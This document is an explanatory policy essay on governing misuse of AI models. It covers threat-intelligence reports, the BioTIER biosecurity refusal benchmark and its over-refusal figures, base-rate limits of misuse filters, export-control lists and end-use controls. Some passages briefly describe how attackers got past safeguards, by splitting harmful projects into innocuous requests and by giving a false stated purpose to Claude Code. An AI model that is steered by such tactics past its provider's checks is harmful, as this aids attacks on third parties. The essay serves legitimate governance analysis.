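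Anthropic's latest collection, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The news site CyberScoop highlights a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits, and breaches by affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* also describes cases involving state surveillance, weapons software and biology.

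Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on how its threat intelligence team works, lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools and enforcement staff. Some misuse therefore comes to the company's attention only because somebody outside has noticed something, perhaps a victim's security firm that found traces of an attack.

In October 2025 OpenAI said it had no evidence that its models were giving attackers novel offensive capabilities (IT Brew, 2025). The misuse documented since then mostly fits that description. Models have given people ordinary skills quickly and cheaply, which is still harmful when those people are attacking banks. But OpenAI made its statement six months before Mythos Preview, and a model that strong can clearly offer an attacker something new. The modest record of 2025 is therefore a poor basis for predicting the misuse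 of models like it.

### The same ability in defenders' hands

A restricted Anthropic model has also helped fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, and each fix started with information that would have been useful to an attacker.

Firefox's code is public, and outside security researchers legitimately examine it all the time, so a stranger's request to look for flaws in it is no sign of bad intent. Using ARTEX is just as ambiguous, because a hired tester and an intruder can run it the same way.

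The overlap is even greater in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. On 5 December 2026 the two companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They had found weaknesses and reported them to the US government, but said they posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

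Cryptographers test a cipher by trying to break it, so a safeguard against developing new attacks will hinder many of the people whose job is to find out which ciphers are still safe, unless the companies can tell who they are. Defenders also can't always use a discovery as quickly as Firefox's engineers can. A browser update reaches most users within days or weeks, whereas replacing a widely used cipher takes years because so many machines depend on it. The companies' decision to share the findings with only a small group makes sense for that reason, even though it delays some of the people who would help with the repair.

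### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* that whether an output does harm depends on who uses it, what for, and what defences it meets. A model usually has little information about any of these, so, they argued, work on the model alone cannot make it safe against misuse.

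One example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline at work. The harm is in the web page or attachment, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. A developer therefore could not make a model refuse to write phishing emails without making it refuse to write ordinary emails too.

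Most defences against misuse should be outside the model, where the harm would occur. For example, email services can scan messages, and browsers can block known malicious sites. Anyone assessing a model should also measure its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools.

The Iranian articles and the requests to find flaws in Firefox both fit this argument almost perfectly. But there are several replies to it, some better than others.

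A year earlier, Anderljung and Hazell had argued for restricting a capability when the possible harm is large and later defences are weak. Narayanan and Kapoor would leave much of the defence to the owners of vulnerable systems, but those defences can be weak too. The Korean banks had left customers' data on systems that an inexperienced attacker could break into.

Models are also given more context now than they were in 2024. A chatbot writing one email has very little, but a coding agent working through an attack has the target's name, the results of each attempt and often some of the stolen data. The provider hosting the agent can combine this with the account's history and location, and check whether similar accounts are doing the same thing. It can then sometimes recognise an operation in which no single request is clearly malicious.

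Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this supports them, because a system that monitors accounts is separate from the model and would not be included in a copy run on another computer. Monitoring lets a provider make a hosted service safer than the model alone, which is useful, but their title is still correct about the model.

The strongest case against them is that some knowledge, such as detailed instructions for making a pandemic virus, may be too dangerous to give to anyone who asks. If a developer can identify a request for such knowledge from its content, it doesn't need to know who sent it. This depends on whether models can recognise those requests without also refusing ordinary biology questions, which researchers have begun to measure.

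### BioTIER: recognising dangerous biology

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of which biology questions a model refuses and which it answers. SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological catastrophes, had 15 specialists with doctoral-level expertise write 542 prompts by hand and approve each one by consensus over three rounds. They sorted the prompts into three sets according to who should get an answer.

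| Set | Prompts | Content | What a model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The most dangerous information | Refuse everyone |
| Biomedical Dual Use Research of Concern | 149 | Research knowledge that somebody could misuse | Refuse the public, answer verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including questions close to dangerous topics | Always answer |

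SecureBio combined the top two sets, which contain the dangerous prompts, into a refusal score. A publicly available model should decline all 398 of these prompts. The harmless prompts in the Related Biology set give a separate score for answering. Both scores are needed because a model could get a perfect score on one of them by refusing every prompt or answering every prompt.

The researchers tested 52 models, released between 2022 and 2026 by 10 major developers. The share of dangerous prompts that a model refused ranged from under 10 per cent to almost all. The models that rarely refused were often older or smaller, and every open-weight model refused fewer than half. Almost every model answered almost all of the harmless prompts, and none answered fewer than 75 per cent.

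The most cautious models answered somewhat fewer harmless questions. SecureBio found that the questions they wrongly refused were mostly closely related to a dangerous topic, and seldom plainly innocent biology. It concludes that developers can reduce the conflict between safety and usefulness by better defining the boundary between dangerous and harmless questions. That is plausible, and the results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro give it some support. The model's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30 per cent in the three months when the researchers were finishing the work, and it answered no fewer harmless ones.

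Other models did not show a similar improvement over the same period. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused fewer dangerous prompts than before, and Claude Opus 4.8 barely changed. A provider can adjust its filters without releasing a new model, so a test score applies only to the service as it was on the day of the test. This makes it harder for a regulator to approve a model on the basis of a single test.

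BioTIER is good evidence that the best safeguards can recognise dangerous topics in biology, but not that they can recognise dangerous people. Specialists wrote each prompt to fit clearly into one of the sets, whereas an actual attacker has an incentive to make a request look as if it belongs in another. SecureBio plans to test resistance to jailbreaks, such as the safeguard bypass that led to a US government order in June 2026, but has not yet done so. It also plans to add languages other than English and to judge the quality of the answers, since a useless answer currently counts the same as a dangerously good one.

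The middle set also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The right response to those 149 prompts, more than a quarter of the test, depends on who is asking, which a company can't tell from the wording. To serve both groups, it would have to find out which of its customers are verified researchers.

Misuse is harder to restrict in software than in biology. Biologists can do a great deal of useful work without asking how to weaponise a virus, so banning such questions hardly hinders them. In a version of BioTIER for cybersecurity, the middle set would probably be by far the largest, and comparatively few requests would be refused to everyone, because people who defend software have to find its flaws.

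### Why an accurate filter flags mostly innocent people

A user can also split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. MITRE records that the spies did this in 2025. To recognise it, a provider has to judge the whole account, not each request alone. But when misuse is rare, even a provider that judges accounts very accurately can flag more innocent users than harmful ones.

Suppose a model has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are malicious. These figures are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose also that the provider's filter catches 99 per cent of the malicious users and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the others.

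| | Malicious users | Legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 |

The filter flags 10,098 people altogether, and 99 of them are malicious. That is about 1 per cent. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result directly:

P(malicious given a flag) = (0.99 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

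A flag from the filter raises the chance that a given user is malicious from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. Most flagged users are still legitimate, because legitimate users outnumber malicious ones so heavily that even a small error rate among them produces many false flags.

Catching more attackers would barely help, since the filter already catches 99 of the 100. For half the flagged users to be malicious, it could wrongly flag only about 1 legitimate user in 10,000, a hundred times fewer than in the example. BioTIER can't show whether any safeguard is that precise. Even if its 144 harmless prompts were a random sample of real questions, a model that answered them all could still have a true rate of wrong refusals as high as about 2 per cent. In fact, the specialists deliberately included many prompts that are close to the boundary, so a model's error rate in everyday use may be much lower.

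A filter's flags are more often correct when it is applied to a narrower group in which attackers are more common. In the earlier example, 10,000 people asked a model to find flaws in a program and 10 were attackers, which is ten times the proportion here. The same filter would flag about 10 attackers and 100 legitimate users, so roughly 9 per cent of its flags would be correct. This is a reason for providers to monitor closely only where requests are risky, and not where people are asking for recipes.

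A second check can also help a great deal if it uses different information. If a provider ran another equally accurate filter on the 10,098 flagged users, and its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, about 98 malicious users and 100 legitimate ones would remain. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap. Both filters could flag a penetration tester, for example, because the tester is doing what attackers do. Evidence of the tester's identity or of a contract with the target would be more useful than checking the same requests again.

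Human reviewers could also check the flags. At 15 minutes each, 10,098 accounts would take about 2,500 hours. If that many flags arrived every month, the work would require around 16 full-time reviewers, which a large AI company can afford. The reviewers might still be unable to decide. In the Korean case, investigators had the attacker's session histories, but accounts of the motive still differed. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker wanted money, while Bot Mutiny relays a report that the records showed no specific plan to make any.

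A filter with a 1 per cent success rate can still be useful, depending on what the provider does with a flag. Closing 9,999 innocent people's accounts to remove 99 malicious ones would be hard to justify for most kinds of misuse, but declining one request, or asking a few questions first, harms those people much less. Even if every legitimate user it flagged lost the whole value of the service, the filter would do more good than harm if the average malicious user did more than about 101 times as much damage as the average legitimate user gained. A forged byline on a small website probably doesn't do that much damage, but an attack on a bank easily could.

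The calculation also assumes that catching a malicious user stops them. But a banned user can open a new account or switch to another provider, and an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone reviews the flag.

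## What can lists control, and where do they fail?

A control list regulates an item regardless of who wants it, so no one has to pick out a few attackers among many ordinary users. A supplier checks the item against the list and has a legal duty if it matches an entry. This works best for goods that officials can describe precisely and that change slowly. AI models are hard to describe and change quickly, but governments and researchers have still tried, or proposed, listing their weights, the computing power used to train them, their abilities and their training data.

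### How a list works

The Australia Group is an informal coalition of states that tries to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons. It keeps a list of precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons. One is thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in inks and dyes but which can also be made into mustard gas.

Each entry needs a technical description. Costanzi Research, whose website compares chemical control lists, explains that some lists name only exact chemical structures, while others also name families of chemicals that share a skeleton. An exact entry is easier to check, but a chemist may be able to avoid the control by changing a small part of the molecule.

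Many entries also need a threshold. For instance, US and EU rules exempt most mixtures in which no listed precursor exceeds 30 per cent by weight.

The Group cannot bind anyone, so the duty to get a licence comes from national law. The United States puts dual-use chemicals on its Commerce Control List, and the EU puts them in an annex to its export regulation. An exporter whose product matches an entry may have to apply for a licence, depending on the destination, and officials consider the buyer before granting or refusing it. Listing a product therefore lets officials review a sale before it happens, but doesn't ban the product.

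Amendments can be slow because governments have to agree on a change and then write it into their own laws. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a similar group for conventional arms and dual-use technology, agreed changes in December 2022 that reached the US list ten months later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). Some of its 2019 decisions did not reach the list until March 2021. One of them added the words "to slaughter domestic animals" to an exclusion in the entry for shotguns, according to the Bureau's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021).

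That precision is tedious, but it lets suppliers know in advance what a list covers. An American exporter who is unsure can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which will identify the entry that describes the item or confirm that none does. Officials can check too, since a laboratory can identify thiodiglycol without knowing what the buyer wants it for. American University offers a free web tool that screens chemical names against the lists. When many countries use the same list, a buyer refused in one can't simply order from another.

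Lists are harder to use for chemicals that are common in industry. Costanzi Research notes that the EU listed some of these, but only for export to Syria, where it worried that somebody would make weapons from them. It could not sensibly have required a licence for every export.

### Model weights on the US list

The United States added AI models to its export control list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule mainly tightened controls on AI chips, but it also created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced models. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined these as models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. It called computing power "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures later.

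Exporting such weights required a licence for every destination, with an exception for many transfers to companies based in 18 allied or partner countries and territories. Officials would normally refuse licences elsewhere. BIS was this strict because weights are easy to copy, so a single diversion could be permanent.

The entry did not cover open-weight models. BIS knew of none trained with that much computing power, and it judged that for the time being the benefits of publishing weights, including those for small companies and independent researchers, outweighed the risks.

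Open-weight models also affected the threshold for closed ones. A closed model was exempt if its training had used fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model trained with fewer would leave the list, even one trained with well over 10²⁶. This made sense for a rule against theft, since nobody has much reason to steal a model weaker than one they can download. But it also meant that the government would stop controlling a dangerous ability once anybody could download a model that had it.

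The government decided not to enforce the rule and rescinded it about 18 months later, so accounts that report either step are correct. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later the rule was still legally in effect, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule and confirmed that the government had never enforced it. The rescission took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule restricts chips, including those in data centres that supply large amounts of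 computing power to Chinese companies.

In the meantime, exporters lost the clarity that is the main advantage of a list. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) quotes Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, who called the situation "really scary" and said she would advise companies to comply with the rules as published.

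Even with full enforcement, the entry would not have prevented attacks like those on South Korean banks. It controlled where companies could send weights, but anyone who misuses a hosted model as supplied needs only access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. BIS deliberately left people abroad free to use the models in these ways. The regulatory text, archived as AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), let approved foreign data centres keep offering API access unless the United States imposed equivalent restrictions at home.

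### A threshold that triggers safety duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ training operations, but models that cross it don't need a licence. The Act, as quoted by Wang and colleagues, defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. It presumes that any such model above the threshold poses a systemic risk. The provider can argue that its model doesn't, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

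Since August 2025, the Act has required providers of these models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and other attacks. Providers that publish their models' weights are not exempt.

These duties apply to misuse of an unmodified model, because a provider has to consider what people could do with the model as supplied. The threshold only determines which providers have these duties, not who may use a model or which requests it should refuse.

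A rough measure works fairly well for the European threshold because mistakes there do comparatively little harm. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its provider has to do some unnecessary testing and paperwork. Under the American rule, the same mistake could have stopped a company from running its model in a foreign data centre.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a compute threshold is easy to verify and lets regulators act before a model is on the market. But it can miss a disinformation bot that needs little computing power and cover a harmless climate model that needs a lot. They would use technical thresholds only where rules about particular uses are impractical, the risk is severe and comes from the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harms.

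### How a proxy stops working

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), describes how rules like these fail. Legislators often can't turn their real purpose into a workable rule, so they regulate a proxy that is easier to measure. A speed limit of 55 is easier to obey and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though some driving below 55 is dangerous and some above it is safe. A rule becomes misspecified when its proxy no longer serves the purpose. It may be overinclusive, covering things it should leave alone, or underinclusive, missing things it should cover.

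US export controls on supercomputers went wrong in both ways. They were meant to stop other countries from using powerful computers to design missiles and nuclear weapons, and they used speed as the proxy, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second.

| Year | Speed above which controls applied |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000, then 85,000 |

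The threshold rose about 436-fold in nine years, doubling roughly once a year. Without these increases, the controls would have covered more and more computers that buyers could already get from foreign companies.

Raising the limit could not solve the other problem, which was that by the late 1990s people could link ordinary computers, each well below the limit, into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. The government still kept this measure until 2006. According to LawAI, it had no significant relation to the purpose of the controls for nearly seven years.

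The same could happen to training operations. LawAI reports that the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell 200-fold, from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 4 and better methods for the remaining factor of 50. On those assumptions, the number of operations needed for the same result halved about every 8.5 months.

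A list of named models would go out of date even faster, because somebody would have to add each new model with the same ability. A compute threshold covers new models automatically if they are large enough, but it misses whatever people add after training. ARTEX, the tool used against the South Korean banks, contained no model of its own, so no threshold for models could have covered it.

Companies can also design products to fall just outside a rule. After the United States restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, Nvidia modified two of them to comply and sold those versions in China. BIS closed that gap in October 2023. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that if companies redesigned a chip to get around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day". LawAI takes this as a sign that some agencies are willing to update their rules rapidly. The 2023 rule took effect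 within a week of its announcement, but it came a year after the original restrictions.

Wang and colleagues describe a similar case in European farming. EU law regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, a method that may be no safer.

LawAI recommends that legislators state a rule's purpose in its text, frequently review whether the rule still serves that purpose, and let agencies amend the rule quickly. These are sensible precautions against an outdated threshold, but they would not help when a customer misuses an unmodified model, because even an up-to-date threshold does not measure how the model is used.

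### Listing dangerous abilities

A government could instead list the abilities that worry it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, did this in its definition of a dual-use model. One ability it listed was enabling powerful cyberattacks through "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation".

That describes Mythos Preview very well, and would describe a much smaller model with the same ability just as well. It also describes any model good enough to help Firefox's defenders. Limiting the entry to models that write working exploits would hardly help, because defenders use those too.

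A capability list is more promising for abilities that few legitimate users need, such as designing more transmissible viruses.

Officials would still have to measure the ability. Wang and colleagues point out that test results depend heavily on how the tester prompts or adapts the model, so a model could pass an official test and still be dangerous when used by someone more skilled. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* adds that measurements become less reliable when people optimise for them. A developer that needs a low score to avoid a licence duty has an incentive to optimise for one.

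The list would also cover more products over time, as cheaper models gained abilities that only the best had before. The entry would still describe the danger accurately, but the government would be licensing ordinary software. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* reports critics' view that restricting models holds back useful applications while preventing little harm. The paper finds many such criticisms compelling but doesn't try to settle the debate. The criticism seems largely right for software flaws.

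### A temporary entry

BIS can list new technology quickly. *BIS Publishes Final Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs for Emerging Technologies*, a guide by the law firm Arent Fox, describes 0Y521 as a temporary category for hardware, test equipment, materials, software and technology. BIS adds an item by publishing an amendment in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. In January 2020 it used the category for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images.

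Mayer Brown, another law firm, proposed the category for AI models in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government had just restricted two Anthropic models through a letter to the company, which left other developers unsure whether their models might be next. Mayer Brown suggested that once BIS had identified the technical features that concerned it, it could publish an entry so that every developer would know the threshold.

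That would be much fairer than letters to individual companies, but BIS would still have to write the description. It could describe the satellite software by its one job, but a general-purpose model has no single job. BIS would have to describe it by computing power or abilities, and both cause problems in a permanent entry.

A listing might also fail to restrict remote use of hosted models. Mayer Brown notes that in three advisory opinions, the latest from 2014, BIS did not treat remote use of software as an export. The June letter took the opposite view. If the older view applied, a foreign customer could keep sending requests to a listed model without a licence.

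### Listing the data instead

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes listing the data that biological AI models learn from. Each kind of data would be assigned to one of five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on what a model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn | Example of data |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing covered by the levels below | Most biological data |
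| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Viral genomes |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outdoors or avoid detection | Measurements of how viruses bind to different tissues |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and medicines | Transmission rates for different variants |
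| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known ones | Genomes annotated with changes that increase transmission |

BDL-0 data would stay unrestricted, and the rules would get stricter at each higher level. For sensitive data, researchers could run their code in a secure computing environment and take away only results that somebody had checked.

Some evidence suggests that withholding training data limits what a model can do. The developers of ESM3, a model for designing proteins, left out viral proteins, and it performed noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2, a model of genomes, was trained without data from viruses that infect eukaryotes and did poorly at predicting the fitness of human viruses. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans made it better at predicting which variants of the Covid-19 virus would escape immunity.

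Data levels can therefore affect the misuse of unmodified models in a way that the other lists don't. If a model has never learned from the dangerous data, an attacker has to obtain that data and fine-tune the model. This adds a separate step, like enriching uranium, that whoever holds the data can watch for.

Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal assumes that data on how viruses behave adds more dangerous abilities than genome sequences alone. This is uncertain, because several models already predict viral fitness from sequences. If models can also infer other viral traits from ordinary data, the levels will need revising. The proposal concentrates on newly created data, since nobody can recall what laboratories have already published. It would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when sharing is most valuable. The evidence comes from specialised biology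 models, whereas a general-purpose model may learn about viruses from scientific papers.

It is hard to see what a similar list for software would contain. Models learn to find flaws from ordinary code and public records of how programmers fixed it, and programmers need models to learn from that same material.

### How much time can a list buy?

Defenders of lists can accept most of these criticisms and reply that a list needs to work only for a while. BIS argued for the AI Diffusion Rule on this basis, saying that slowing the spread of each generation of models would give people time to understand its risks and develop safeguards before the weights were widely available. For chips, it capped the computing power of many approved foreign data centres at a level about 12 months, or one generation, behind what it expected the most advanced models to need.

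Because the government never enforced the rule, nobody can check whether it would have achieved that. The image-classifier figures allow a rough estimate for a fixed compute threshold. If the operations needed for an ability halve every 8.5 months, an ability that first takes C operations falls below a threshold of L operations after:

time in months = 8.5 × log₂(C ÷ L)

An ability that first needs twice the threshold would fall below it in 8.5 months, and one that needs ten times the threshold would do so in about 28 months. These figures are only a guide, because general-purpose models may not improve at the same rate as a small image classifier did between 2017 and 2021. Theft of the weights would end the delay sooner, while a shortage of chips or skilled developers could prolong it. The supercomputer thresholds also varied in how long they lasted. The 1991 threshold lasted about three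 years, but the government raised the limit three times in 2000 alone.

Even a few months could be enough to patch a browser, though not to replace a widely used cipher.

But the delay helps only if attackers can't use the model in the meantime. The AI Diffusion Rule did not restrict hosted access, so it would not have delayed anyone misusing a hosted model as supplied. A list that covered access as well as weights could delay them, but it would also block the people who need the model to fix the flaws, unless officials had a way to decide whom to let in.

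## What can controls on end use do, and where do they fail?

An end-use control allows most sales and blocks only those for a forbidden purpose. It resembles the general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the duty falls on suppliers, who must judge what a stranger, often in another country, will do with the goods. In 2024, chlorine that an Indian company had sold for treating drinking water was apparently used in an attack in Sudan.

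### The catch-all rule

On 13 December 1990 President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which added a catch-all rule to US export controls. For chemical weapons, an exporter needs a licence for any commodity, software or technology, listed or not, if it knows somebody will use it to make, stockpile or use such weapons in certain countries. Americans also need a licence to knowingly support the export, for instance by financing it or arranging freight. Officials refuse the licence if they think the export would contribute materially to chemical weapons.

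The rule is now in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on dual-use exports. Part 744 has grown a good deal since 1990 and also covers nuclear weapons, missiles, military intelligence and sales to organisations that the government has named. Even an item as ordinary as a paper clip needs a licence if it is for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to ThinkSet, a consultancy's magazine.

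Part 744 already applies to some work on AI. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by Avellar and Grunewald (2026), notes that Americans who help train AI models may need a licence if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The rule covers work for organisations based in countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

A catch-all rule doesn't go out of date as the supercomputer thresholds did. It covers a new chemical or model from its first sale, without anyone having to write a technical description. The difficulty is finding out what the buyer intends to use it for.

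### What an exporter has to know

The US regulations define knowledge to include both certainty about a fact and awareness of a high probability that it is true or will become true. Officials can infer that awareness if the exporter consciously disregarded the evidence or deliberately avoided it.

Exporters should evaluate the information they get in the normal course of business and decide whether they need to look further, according to Berkeley Lab, a US research laboratory that advises its staff on export rules. They don't have to investigate every customer in depth. A red flag is a circumstance that should make them look further, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's stated needs. Avellar and Grunewald add that an exporter must not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they want the goods for.

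An exporter may ask for an end-use statement, in which the buyer declares what the goods are for and often promises not to pass them on. This takes little effort, and it gives prosecutors evidence to use if the buyer lied. It also lets an honest exporter show that it asked. But most of the information comes from the buyer, whose intentions are in question.

After delivery, officials or auditors can check whether the buyer still has the goods and is using them as promised. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective for AI chips, though expensive, but inspections can still fail. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China and to deceive inspectors with dummy servers. The dummies carried the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant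 from the site's local law firm. Inspectors may also be unable to get in. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that licence conditions are hard to audit and enforce once chips are in China.

Resale weakens the rule further. The chip designer Nvidia, for example, isn't liable for what happens after a reseller sells its chips unless Nvidia knew the reseller meant to divert them. Foreign resellers have their own duties under US law, but American officials may have trouble getting those companies' records.

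The government can also prevent an exporter from pleading ignorance. If officials see an unacceptable risk that somebody will use an item for chemical weapons or divert it to that use, they can send the exporter an is-informed letter, which gives notice that the item needs a licence wherever it is going.

The letter is useful when officials have intelligence that no company could have, and it is much faster than amending a list. But it binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor can keep selling the same product until it gets a letter too. The US government used this mechanism to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026.

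### Chlorine for drinking water in Sudan

Sudan's army has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. In September 2024 the RSF held the al-Jaili oil refinery north of Khartoum, and the army was trying to retake it. *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* (Kimball, 2026) reports that, according to an investigation by the broadcaster France 24, the army dropped barrels of chlorine near the refinery on 5 and 13 September.

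The United States accused Sudan's army of using chemical weapons and imposed sanctions in 2025, but it published no evidence. France 24's investigation later that year was the first public corroboration, according to Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan’s Military Using Chlorine Gas*.

France 24 identified the locations of photographs and videos, posted in September 2024, that showed metal containers near small craters and, in one video, a yellow-green cloud. Its journalists also interviewed witnesses and found posts describing the events from supporters of both sides. Human Rights Watch independently confirmed the locations of the videos.

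HRWF's *France 24 proves SAF use of chemical weapons in Sudan’s civil war* reports that five independent chemical weapons experts found the evidence consistent with chlorine barrels dropped from the air, and that only the army could carry out such attacks. ADF Magazine's *Evidence supports claim that Sudan army used chlorine gas against RSF* (2025) quotes Dan Kaszeta, a chemical defence specialist, who said the objects in the images were "clearly chlorine cylinders", of a type that waterworks use worldwide.

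Investigators could trace a chlorine container because it was numbered. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade records and found a series of chlorine shipments from India to Sudan in 2024. The goods descriptions for some shipments corresponded to a cylinder number visible in images that France 24 had obtained. The exporter was Chemtrade International Corporation, an Indian company that sells chlorine for water treatment and other legitimate purposes.

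C4ADS found that the majority owner of the importer, Ports Engineering, was Giad Industrial Group, an army-affiliated company under sanctions. Ports Engineering had also imported goods from a Turkish defence manufacturer. The Sudanese records listed them as chains and boxes, but C4ADS thinks they were probably ammunition belts and boxes.

Chemtrade told France 24 that the importer had assured it the chlorine would serve "only to treat potable water". C4ADS believes that any diversion happened without Chemtrade's knowledge. The assurance was plausible because an estimated 17 million people in Sudan have no safe drinking water and, as Kimball notes, the RSF has destroyed water treatment plants.

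Sudan's government denies using chemical weapons, calling the accusations "baseless" and "political blackmail". Its own inquiry reported no evidence of chemical contamination in Khartoum state, according to News Central TV's *Sudan Army Used Chlorine Gas in Attacks*. An inquiry by the accused government is weak evidence, especially about a gas that disperses quickly. But France 24's investigation is not an official finding either, and experts were still calling for one in September 2026, according to The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry* (2026).

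### What is still unproved about the importer

The evidence that somebody used this chlorine as a weapon is fairly strong, but the evidence about what Ports Engineering intended is much weaker. France 24's *How did chlorine imported to Sudan for water purification end up* (2025) says the company imported the barrels "under the pretext" of producing drinking water, which implies the assurance was a lie. C4ADS more cautiously calls the company the "likely diversion pathway".

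At least three explanations fit the published facts. Ports Engineering may have ordered the chlorine for the army from the start. It may have ordered the chlorine for waterworks and handed some over later, when the army asked or insisted. Or somebody may have taken cylinders from a warehouse or a waterworks without the company's agreement. The company's ownership makes the last explanation less likely, but no published document records the cylinder's route from the port to the aircraft.

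The number also identifies only the cylinder, not the gas inside it, and people refill cylinders. The National reports that a former scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical and biological defence laboratory, saw signs of a crude filling site where somebody had transferred material from larger barrels into smaller containers. If the army did refill containers, using the number to trace a cylinder to its source would not prove where the chlorine came from.

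Chemtrade would have received the same assurance under all three explanations. If Ports Engineering did mean to supply waterworks, the assurance was true when given and became false only when somebody changed the plan, which no exporter could have discovered before it was decided.

A better background check might still have helped, because an importer's ties to an army at war are a red flag. Chemtrade might then have refused the sale or asked which waterworks would receive the gas. C4ADS used the case to urge companies to look harder at buyers in conflict zones. US rules wouldn't normally apply to an Indian company's own chlorine, but the American knowledge test shows how hard the judgement is. Army ties make diversion more likely, but the shortage of clean water also makes the stated use more believable, and refusing all such orders would leave people without treated water.

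Post-delivery checks would have struggled too, because the attacks needed so little. News Central TV reports that the army dropped two barrels. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a shipment contained 200 cylinders and that two had gone to the army. An inspector who picked 20 serial numbers at random and asked to see those cylinders would find nothing wrong about 81 per cent of the time:

P(both missing cylinders escape the sample) = (180 ÷ 200) × (179 ÷ 199) ≈ 0.81

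To be certain, the inspector would have to account for every cylinder, including the empty ones, during a war. Inspecting samples is much better at detecting large-scale diversion, such as the disappearance of half a shipment.

### Usage policies as private end-use controls

AI companies set their own end-use controls through usage policies, which allow almost any use of a model but forbid purposes such as fraud, developing weapons or breaking into other people's computers. The companies enforce these policies by refusing requests and closing accounts.

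A policy like this can do very little if there is no way to enforce it. The notice against using ARTEX on live systems did not stop the attacker in South Korea. A company that hosts a model is better able to enforce its policy because it can keep monitoring the customer after the first sale, which Chemtrade could not do.

Much of what an AI company knows about a customer's purpose comes from the customer. The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 got past its safeguards by giving what was in effect a false end-use statement.

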